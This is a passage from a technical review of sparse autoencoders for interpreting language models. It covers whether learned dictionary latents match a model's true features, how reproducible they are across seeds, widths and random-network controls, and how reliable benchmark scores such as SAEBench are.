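Neurons also write too many vectors on each token for these to be the terms of a sparse sum. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the 14,000 neurons needed per token average about 780 per layer, which is more than the 640 dimensions of its residual stream. In the largest, the average is about 4,600 per layer for 5,376 dimensions. An autoencoder that reconstructs the stream from a hundred or so latents can't be using a separate latent for each neuron's contribution. If its latents do match features of the stream, each must combine the contributions of many neurons.

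### Why a wide dictionary doesn't settle it

Counting an autoencoder's live latents does not show whether a model has more features than dimensions. Nearly all the latents might fire in a 65,536-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, but the researcher chose that dictionary's width. Spare latents can lower the loss by covering combinations of features, splitting general features into narrower ones or tiling a circle, which raises the count of live latents without changing the number of features.

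*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives some of these errors from the training objective. Earlier work had attributed splitting to sparsity pressure in wide dictionaries and hedging to reconstruction pressure, but the paper shows that both errors come from the two pressures together and can occur in narrow dictionaries. They can arise even when features are uncorrelated, as long as the features often occur together. Two independent features, each present on 60% of tokens, occur together on 36% of them, which can be enough to make mixed latents worthwhile. A narrower dictionary therefore wouldn't give a trustworthy count of features either.

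*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sets a stricter standard. The feature directions have to overlap, and a stated decoder has to recover more features than the layer has dimensions. For the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, that would mean at least 2,305 features, each readable separately from the others. A decoder with thresholds can also pick out combinations, such as "plural animal" in the example above, so one would also have to show that the model uses each feature as a separate variable. One way is to change a single feature and check that later layers respond as if only that feature had changed. Neither the neuron studies nor the work on dictionaries has shown this for thousands of features at once.

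Such a count would still depend on how finely features are divided. In Cammarata's vision networks, one car neuron in a small model corresponds to many specific car neurons in a large one, much as one latent in a narrow dictionary corresponds to several in a wide one. Elhage and colleagues preferred a definition that counts every kind of car as a feature if some larger network would dedicate a neuron to it. Under that definition, the small network contains only the kinds it can tell apart from other cars, and identifying them requires experiments on the network rather than a count of its neurons or of the latents trained on it.

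## Retraining with other seeds, sizes and data

If an autoencoder's latents are the model's own features, another autoencoder should find them again when trained with a different random seed, more latents or different text. Researchers can test this on a real model without knowing its true features. Failure is stronger evidence against the latents than success is in their favor, because every training run may make the same mistake.

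### When only one dictionary fits

A set of features is identifiable if the data fix it uniquely, apart from the order and scale of the features. Mathematicians found conditions for this well before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Suppose that every activation equals $Az$ exactly, where the columns of the dictionary $A$ are the feature directions and the code $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. According to the summary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), Hillar and Sommer (2015) and others proved that the features are then identifiable among dictionaries with the same number of directions and the same $k$, provided that the directions don't overlap too much and the features occur in enough different combinations.

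One way to state the requirement on overlap is that, for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma \|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

The number $2k$ appears because two codes with $k$ active features each can differ in at most $2k$ entries. If two different codes gave the same activation, their difference $v$ would satisfy $Av = 0$, which the inequality rules out. The directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the first section meet the requirement for $k = 1$, because no two of them are parallel. They fail it for $k = 2$, which is why the activation $(3,4)$ had more than one possible code.

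In $d$ dimensions, any $d + 1$ directions are linearly dependent, so an overcomplete dictionary can meet the requirement only if $k$ is at most $d/2$. For Gemma-2-2B this allows up to 1,152 active features. A small $\gamma$ can amplify errors in the activations. For example, two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99 force $\gamma$ down to 0.1 or less, so an error in the activation can produce an error ten times as large in the code.

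The requirement on variety is harder to meet. In the version that Peng and colleagues use, every combination of $k$ features has to be possible, with strengths that vary freely. Many combinations never occur in language. For example, a token can't be both "short" and "cabinet", and it can't be "short" without starting with S.

### Features that always occur together

Earlier sections described two features that always occur in the same proportion, so the activations contain only their sum. Letting the strengths vary doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose features 1 and 2 point along the two axes of a plane and are both always present, with strengths between 1 and 2. Every activation then lies between the directions $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. A dictionary with latents along those two directions reconstructs every activation exactly, with at most two latents active.

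Training a TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ doesn't favour the true pair of latents over the wrong pair, while an L1 penalty favours the wrong pair because its values have a smaller sum. For the activation $(1,1)$, the true latents have values of 1 each, totalling 2, while the wrong ones have values of about 0.75 each, totalling 1.49.

The data can reveal a feature that never occurs alone, as long as the features it occurs with vary. For example, if feature 1 sometimes occurs with feature 2 and sometimes with feature 3, the activations lie in two planes that meet only along the direction of feature 1. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore assumes that some pairs of inputs share only the feature to be identified, and that no two features always occur together.

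### Stable directions and stable codes

Nelson and colleagues proved that two training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes if both autoencoders reconstruct the activations with little error, the combinations of latents vary enough, and the latents active on any two inputs overlap little. They also proved that the codes can differ even when the dictionary is stable, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents.

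They then trained pairs of TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. After they paired the latents one to one, the average similarity between the decoder vectors was 0.81. The codes agreed much less, with a measured overlap corresponding to about 23 shared latents out of the 40 that each autoencoder used per token.

Allowing latents to take negative values raised the similarity to 0.87 and the overlap to about 31 of 40. This fits the earlier finding that many frequently active latents come in opposite pairs. A stronger encoder that refines its code in five steps gave the lowest reconstruction error, but the overlap fell to about 22 of 40. On artificial data, the same encoder had produced almost identical codes in every run.

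Nelson and colleagues attribute this difference to the optimiser. Another possible reason is that their theorem requires a small reconstruction error, and the error was 0.001 on the simpler artificial data but 0.148 on Pythia, where the activations may not be exact sparse sums.

These results assume that the network stores its variables linearly. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) studied when training leads to linear storage, using networks trained to classify inputs whose label probabilities depend on underlying variables through a linear map followed by a softmax. If the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are independent combinations of variables that affect the labels, the best network stores those combinations linearly. Even if the variables outnumber the dimensions, sparse variables can still be recovered if different sparse codes give different activations.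 If there are fewer dimensions than combinations, the best network's representation is generally nonlinear. A model with too few dimensions might therefore store some variables in a form that no dictionary of fixed directions can describe exactly.

### The same activations with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one between the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

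Only 42% of the latents were shared between autoencoders trained with different seeds. For an autoencoder with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. In a comparison of nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that reaches zero.

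A readable latent may still depend on the seed, since many of the unshared latents were readable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given a description of this latent could predict quite reliably where it fired (a score of 0.87 out of 1), but the latent's similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

There are at least two possible explanations for why different runs learn different features. Each dictionary may be too small to hold all of the model's rare features, so different runs pick different ones. Or there may be many equally good ways to divide up the activations, none of which the model itself uses. If dictionary size were the whole problem, the overlap between runs should eventually rise as dictionaries get wider. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell, although even their widest dictionaries may be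 far too narrow. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

Longer training increased the overlap, while a larger $k$ reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, which may be why earlier results looked better. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that previous studies of GPT-2, which used ReLU autoencoders with fewer latents, had found over 90% of latents in both runs.

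### What changes between runs

With only two seeds, one can't tell a latent that rarely reappears from one that usually does but was absent from the second run by chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder vector whose similarity to that latent's was at least 0.7.

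The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because the encoder vectors didn't have to match. Training for longer, even on 10 billion tokens, reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

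The unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features random directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The theory predicts this, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so different combinations of them can produce the same activation. A weekday circle might be unstable for a similar reason, since its latents could end up at different angles in different runs.

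In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. That is far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Crowded subspaces can explain instability, but it isn't clear how much of GPT-2's instability they explain.

Stability alone is also a poor reason to choose a design. With about 62 active latents, an L1 autoencoder had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. A strong bias in the objective can lead every run to the same answer. For example, the absorbed code for "short" has a lower L1 penalty than the correct one whatever the seed.

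### Dictionaries of different widths

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some width would give a dictionary that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. Their main experiments used eight autoencoders trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

Stitching compares two dictionaries of different widths by inserting latents from the wider one into the narrower one and measuring the reconstruction error. A latent whose similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7 usually reduced the error, because it added something the dictionary had been missing. A latent with a close match usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice, so such latents had to replace their counterparts instead.

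Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the narrowest. One of these 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the narrowest dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the wider one. The narrowest dictionary was therefore incomplete and not just less precise.

In feature splitting, several finer latents in a wider dictionary replace one general latent, as with the base64 latents in the one-layer model. Leask and colleagues found that some of the latents with close matches resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary at once, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square". This suggests that widening a dictionary does more than split its latents, because splitting alone would produce each finer latent from a single general one.

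"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents can be broken into simpler parts by training a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used four on average to reconstruct each of 49,152 decoder vectors. The vector for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The second autoencoder's latents closely resembled those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder of similar width. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

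This is good evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries are composites, but weaker evidence that the model has no indivisible features. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and some of the rest may be specific to Einstein. An Einstein latent that had absorbed the direction for "scientist" would also split this way, even if the model had separate features for "Einstein" and "scientist". Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing the dictionary width that works best for the task.

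### How fixed features could give changing dictionaries

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries could vary with seed and width even if the model has one true set of features, which they call atomic. They postulate that there are $M$ directions and a code with at most $K$ nonzero entries, all positive, such that $f(x) = Az(x)$ for every possible input $x$. The directions must also satisfy the inequality on overlap given above, with $K$ in place of $k$.

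From this they prove a stronger uniqueness theorem than the classical one, which compared only dictionaries with the same size and sparsity. Suppose that another dictionary, with $M'$ directions that also satisfy the inequality and at most $K'$ active at once, describes every activation exactly. Then:

- $K'$ can't be smaller than $K$.
- If $M' = M$ and $K' = K$, the two dictionaries are the same.
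- If $M' < M$, then $K'$ is at least $2K$.

The case $K = 1$ shows where the factor of two comes from. Each activation is then a multiple of a single feature direction, so the activations lie on $M$ separate rays. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions can't have one for every ray, so it needs at least two directions instead of one to describe at least one of the rays. For larger $K$, the proof uses a theorem about matching the members of two groups to show the same doubling.

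The theorem depends on assumptions that trained dictionaries may violate. A dictionary with latents for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" fails the overlap inequality whenever $K$ is at least 2, because the "red triangle" direction is a combination of the other two. The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude one of the main errors that training can cause. The theorem also requires that any $K$ features can occur together, which is false when some features are mutually exclusive.

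Real dictionaries are inexact and probably too narrow, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is present, and number the features from most to least common. The tail mass of a dictionary with $m$ latents is

$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M$$

This is the average number of features per input that are not among the $m$ most common. The dictionary recovers feature $i$, both its direction and when it is active, if

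$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary gets wider, the tail mass shrinks and rarer features pass the threshold. The common ones that a narrow dictionary found should stay. The proof assumes that the autoencoder uses the right $K$, that its loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and that every feature sometimes occurs without any given other.

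The result is a very weak guarantee. If a feature's frequency is proportional to the inverse square of its rank, then even with $C = 1$, a dictionary of 4,096 latents would be sure to recover only about the 64 most common features. The constant in the proof exceeds $10^{3000}$ for $K = 32$, the smallest $K$ in the experiments. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and in simulations with eight features per activation, autoencoders recovered a much larger share. The principle thus gives a reason to expect common features to appear first and persist, but it can't be used to predict how many will.

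A third theorem covers families in which a parent feature always appears with one of its two children. A wide enough dictionary should have a separate latent for the parent and for each child, active exactly when that feature is present. The children's directions are less certain, because a child's decoder vector can lose some of the parent's direction while the parent's latent compensates.

### Tests from 512 to 131,072 latents

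Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into one vector, which search systems compare with the vectors of other texts. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million of these vectors, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072.

A latent counted as persistent if its decoder vector had a match in every wider dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7 and one-to-one pairing in each comparison. At a width of 4,096, 73% of the latents for the Gemini model and 69% for Nemotron were persistent. Comparing the latents' activity instead of their decoder vectors gave 60% and 66%.

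They had increased the number of active latents with the width, from 32 in the narrowest four dictionaries to 128 in the widest two. To check whether this mattered, they retrained some of the narrower dictionaries with 128 active latents. They also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries with another seed. The table gives the results for Gemini:

| Width | Active latents | Matched in another seed | Matched in all wider dictionaries | Same, with 128 active latents |
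|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 92% | 59% | 43% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87% | 73% | 59% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54% | 48% | 39% |

The figure of about 70% comes from the most favourable of these widths. At 32,768, fewer than half the latents persisted, although there were only two wider dictionaries to compare. But changing the seed alone removed almost as many, so most of the loss at that width may be due to unstable training rather than a real difference between widths. The number of persistent latents still rose with width, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as expected under the recovery principle. This rise is hard to explain if wider dictionaries replace every general latent with narrower ones.

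More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory also predicts. In each of the three widest source dictionaries, the persistent latent was the more common one in 80% to 92% of pairs of one persistent and one non-persistent latent. The theory could also be consistent with Paulo and Belrose's results if runs agree on common features and differ on rare ones.

To test the effect of the training text, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections. One contained all the data, two came from dividing most of the data into Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia text, and two came from dividing it at random. Between dictionaries trained on any two collections, 26% to 59% of the latents matched. The share for principal components was at most 15%, and usually about 1%.

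Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because they must be perpendicular and a change in the data can rotate many of them at once. A clustering method such as k-means would have been harder to beat, because if two collections both contain many texts about food, k-means may find a cluster centre for food in each. Peng and colleagues used k-means to compare how common clusters and latents are, but not to test how well the directions match across collections.

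### Parent features that disappear and return

The theory also predicts that if a general latent disappears through feature splitting as the dictionary grows, it should come back when the dictionary is wide enough. Peng and colleagues tested this with single words, city names and species names, which all form known hierarchies. Across the three sets, average recovery at every level of the hierarchy was best at one of the two largest dictionary widths.

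In the Gemini model, they found the best latent for words beginning with "a" at each width and measured how often it fired on words with particular first two letters:

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, other latents fired instead of the general one on most of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". The widest dictionary also had latents for these letter pairs, but its general latent fired on nearly all the words again.

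Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents available for a family of features, such as the parent "pet" with the children "dog" and "cat". If only one latent is available, it has to cover the whole family, so it points mostly towards "pet". With two, the best choice is one for "pet plus dog" and one for "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, the parent and both children can each have their own. They call mixed directions such as "pet plus dog" molecules. In their view, Leask and colleagues' Einstein latent would be a molecule that might split into separate latents in a larger dictionary.

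However, the disappearance and return seem to depend more on sparsity than on width. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower dictionaries the same 128 active latents as the widest ones, the effect no longer occurred. As with absorption, a tight limit on active latents encourages molecules at any width. This complicates the comparison with Leask and colleagues, whose dictionaries had 35 to 44 active latents at every width. Their wide dictionaries may have contained so many composites because too few latents could be active. Repeating the stitching experiment with several values of L0 would test this.

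### How much a match means

Most of these studies count two directions as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never be this close, so the matches aren't accidental. But the threshold is too loose to show that a latent is pure. The absorbed latent $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ from the spelling example would match either $p$ or $c$, since its similarity with each is 0.71. If a latent persists at this threshold, a wider dictionary contains a similar one, but the two may still differ in ways that matter for absorption.

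The findings also may not carry over to residual streams, the activations that most autoencoders describe. An embedding summarises a whole text, while a residual stream has a vector for every token and also carries information that later layers need. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. An embedding is also the model's output, so no later layer uses it, and researchers can't change a direction and measure the effect on the rest of the model. They can only measure how the change affects comparisons with other texts.

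This makes it harder to know whether a persistent latent is a variable of the model or a regularity in the text. Food, jazz and the Beatles are common subjects, and any good representation of the texts would distinguish them. Agreement between collections makes the result less dependent on one set of texts, but the collections share many subjects. Agreement between models is ambiguous in the same way. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the widest Gemini dictionary had a counterpart in the Nemotron dictionary with an activity correlation of at least 0.7. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may be learning the same atomic features, but the two dictionaries could also agree because both models were given the same texts.

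The best evidence that persistence depends on the model comes from GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, using the same text. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. Regularities in the text are therefore not enough to make a dictionary reproducible. Training GPT-2 must have arranged its activations so that different autoencoder runs find similar directions.

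Removing stable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions more than removing unstable ones, but this doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses each stable direction as a separate variable. Removing any large part of an activation would do harm, regardless of how it was divided into directions. A stricter test would change one stable latent at a time and check that the output changes only as the latent's description predicts.

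## Random networks and frozen random dictionaries

A latent may be readable because of patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. An autoencoder could find a latent for the word "papers" in any network that gives the word a consistent vector, even an untrained one. One study tested how well autoencoders score when the language model's weights are replaced with random numbers, and another tested them with part of the autoencoder fixed at random values.

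### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared several versions of the models:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
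- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- the model's own starting weights, from before training
- a control that keeps the trained weights but receives new random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that no word has a consistent vector

A Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the latent fires on the tokens marked in a passage. The three random versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. Reconstruction measures such as explained variance were also broadly similar. Loss recovered is uninformative for random networks, because they predict text badly with or without the reconstruction.

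The interpretability score was also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained very small autoencoders, with twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. These explained clearly less variance than the standard autoencoders but had similar interpretability scores.

The paper's first version, "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", took the results to suggest that autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The revised version instead criticises the scores, because a high average score doesn't prove that latents reflect learned computation. Autoencoders on trained models may still capture some of that computation.

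### Single words and broader meanings

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents from trained and random models differed in ways the scores didn't measure. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens in the passages that activated it most. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it tended to be lower, and the latents didn't become more complex in later layers.

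In a random version of Pythia-6.9B, for instance, one latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The passages share only that string of letters, but the automatic description mentions people or entities with authority. In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 fires on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

In the random models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description predicted its activity. The trained model also had latents that responded to many tokens but still had accurate descriptions. Training seems to add these latents, and an average over all latents hides them.

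Commenters on the forum LessWrong gave a similar explanation in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One argued that single-token latents are the easiest kind for a language model to explain, so a network with many of them will score well. The discussion also cites a control experiment that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its latents fired on single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them.

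These replies make it more plausible that autoencoders find learned structure in trained models, but they don't make the average score good evidence for it. Reproducibility across seeds is better evidence because it distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment.

### How a random network can look sparse

The embedding layer of a random transformer meets the sparsity and overcompleteness conditions without training. Each position holds the vector of one token, so the activation is one of about 50,000 directions in a space that has 512 dimensions in the smallest Pythia model.

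Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ doesn't destroy such a code. If $x = a_1 f_1 + \dots + a_M f_M$, then

$$Wx = a_1 (Wf_1) + \dots + a_M (Wf_M)$$

The directions change, but the coefficients stay the same, so the result is just as sparse. An autoencoder trained on $Wx$ could therefore learn latents for the same words.

Nonlinear layers can complicate this, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial activations through a random two-layer MLP. Some were sparse sums of known features, and others were Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. Before the MLP, autoencoders could reconstruct the sparse sums with a much sparser code than they needed for the noise. After the MLP, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that random MLP outputs are fairly easy to encode sparsely regardless of the input. A random MLP also made real word vectors easier to encode.

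The apparent sparsity in a random transformer could therefore come from the text, the network's architecture or both, and Heap and colleagues don't determine which. The result also weakens the earlier comparison in which Gao and colleagues found GPT-2's activations easier to reconstruct than random noise, because the activations of a random network might be easier to reconstruct than noise too.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

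Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns to use them.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors keep their random starting values. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

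If the usual scores measure how well an autoencoder has learned the model's features, the fully trained version should do much better than all three. Korznikov and colleagues trained the autoencoders on 500 million tokens, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each dictionary had 32 latents for every activation dimension.

The comparison used explained variance, automated interpretability and two further scores. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates examples with and without a concept, such as text in a particular language, and measures how accurately that latent classifies new examples. Random guessing would score 0.5.

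RAVEL tests whether one can use latents to change one fact about something without changing others. Suppose the model completes "Paris is in" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". To change only the country:

1. Encode the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the autoencoder.
2. Learn which latent values to copy from Tokyo's code into that of Paris.
3. Decode the mixed code, put it back into the model at the token "Paris", and let the model continue.

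The edit succeeds if the model now outputs Japan as Paris's country but still outputs French as its language. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and RAVEL averages the two.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. All scores except interpretability are averages over three seeds.

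| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing, best latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

### Checking the headline result

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieves all three scores. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing.

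Across the three layers, full training did better than a baseline by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 of 30 on probing and in 20 of 30 on editing.

The editing gap is larger than it looks, because an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 just for leaving the other facts alone. Replacing the whole activation for Paris with Tokyo's would also score about 0.5, since it would change the intended fact along with all the others. Above this baseline, full training gains 0.22, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. The frozen encoder's result is still surprising, since random activation patterns with a learned decoder achieved more than half the gain of full training.

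By the same calculation, the ties in other layers are uninformative. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. In Llama, the fully trained one scored 0.53 and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. None of these autoencoders edited facts well. By layer 19, attention may already have copied the relevant facts to later tokens, as happened with first letters in the spelling experiment. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports RAVEL scores of 0.49 to 0.50 for autoencoders on Pythia-160M, whether they were trained on 5 million or 50 million tokens, so that model probably has the same problem.

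### How much the soft-frozen decoder learns

A cosine similarity of 0.8 with a random start sounds restrictive, but it leaves a lot of room. Let $r$ be a latent's starting direction and $f$ a feature perpendicular to it. The vector

$$w = 0.8r + 0.6f$$

has length one and meets the constraint, and its similarity to the feature is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to nearly every starting vector. Training can therefore turn almost any latent a long way towards almost any feature.

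Several latents together can match $f$ more closely than one can. If four latents each have a similarity of 0.6 to $f$ and their random parts are perpendicular to one another, their sum has a similarity of 0.83 to $f$, because the random parts add up more slowly than the parts along $f$. This could help in RAVEL, which can copy many latents at once.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary feature lies within any latent's permitted range is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a latent pointing exactly along the feature, but not one partly aligned with it.

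They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a latent's similarity to a feature perpendicular to its starting direction can be at most 0.31, yet the RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their view that a high score requires little accuracy in individual directions. But when they completely froze decoders with the same kind of random start, RAVEL fell to 0.56 and explained variance fell from 0.69 to 0.43, so even the small learned part evidently contributed much of the performance.

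Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most decoder vectors had hardly moved from their random initial values. After 10%, most had a similarity of around 0.8 to those values. The soft-frozen decoder therefore resembles a decoder early in training more than a random decoder.

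*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, when training data are limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the decoder vectors from different seeds are hardly more similar than random dictionaries would be. Stopping training when the loss curve flattens may therefore be too early, because the directions may not have settled.

### Scores that ignore the dictionary

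The frozen decoder baseline does well on probing because probing uses only the latents' values, which its fully trained encoder computes. The encoder also determines interpretability scores, which depend on where a latent fires and not on what it adds to the reconstruction.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin's audit of SAEBench, demonstrates this directly. Chanin took a public autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder vectors, so that each latent kept its own encoder but had another latent's decoder vector. He also tested an autoencoder with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same L0.

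| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An autoencoder with a useless dictionary can thus have interpretability and probing scores that look perfect. But its RAVEL score falls below 0.5, presumably because the decoded activation is so wrong that the model also loses the facts it was supposed to keep.

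The completely random autoencoder did worse than the original on every score, so these tests can distinguish training from no training at all. But its probing score was still 0.74, which someone without the comparison might take as evidence of a weak but meaningful autoencoder. One reason the score is so high is that probing uses labelled examples to choose from thousands of latents, and with that many random latents, some will correlate with the concept by chance.

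### Noise and true quality in SAEBench

Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on one fixed autoencoder to calculate how far apart two single results must be for the difference to be reliable. The minimum difference was 0.016 for interpretability, 0.004 for RAVEL, and 0.035 for probing with one latent, which is more than the headline gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Probing with 113 datasets instead of five could detect a difference of 0.004, so it would be a better test of the frozen baselines.

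This covers only noise in the evaluation, and retraining the same design adds more. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each and could confidently tell the variants apart on only seven of 34 measures. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL and the larger version of probing, with one latent and with five. On the standard one-latent probing score, a different variant won with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily choose one because of a lucky seed.

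A score can also be consistent but measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, ranked them by each score, and compared those rankings with the ranking by MCC, which measures how well the decoder vectors match the true features.

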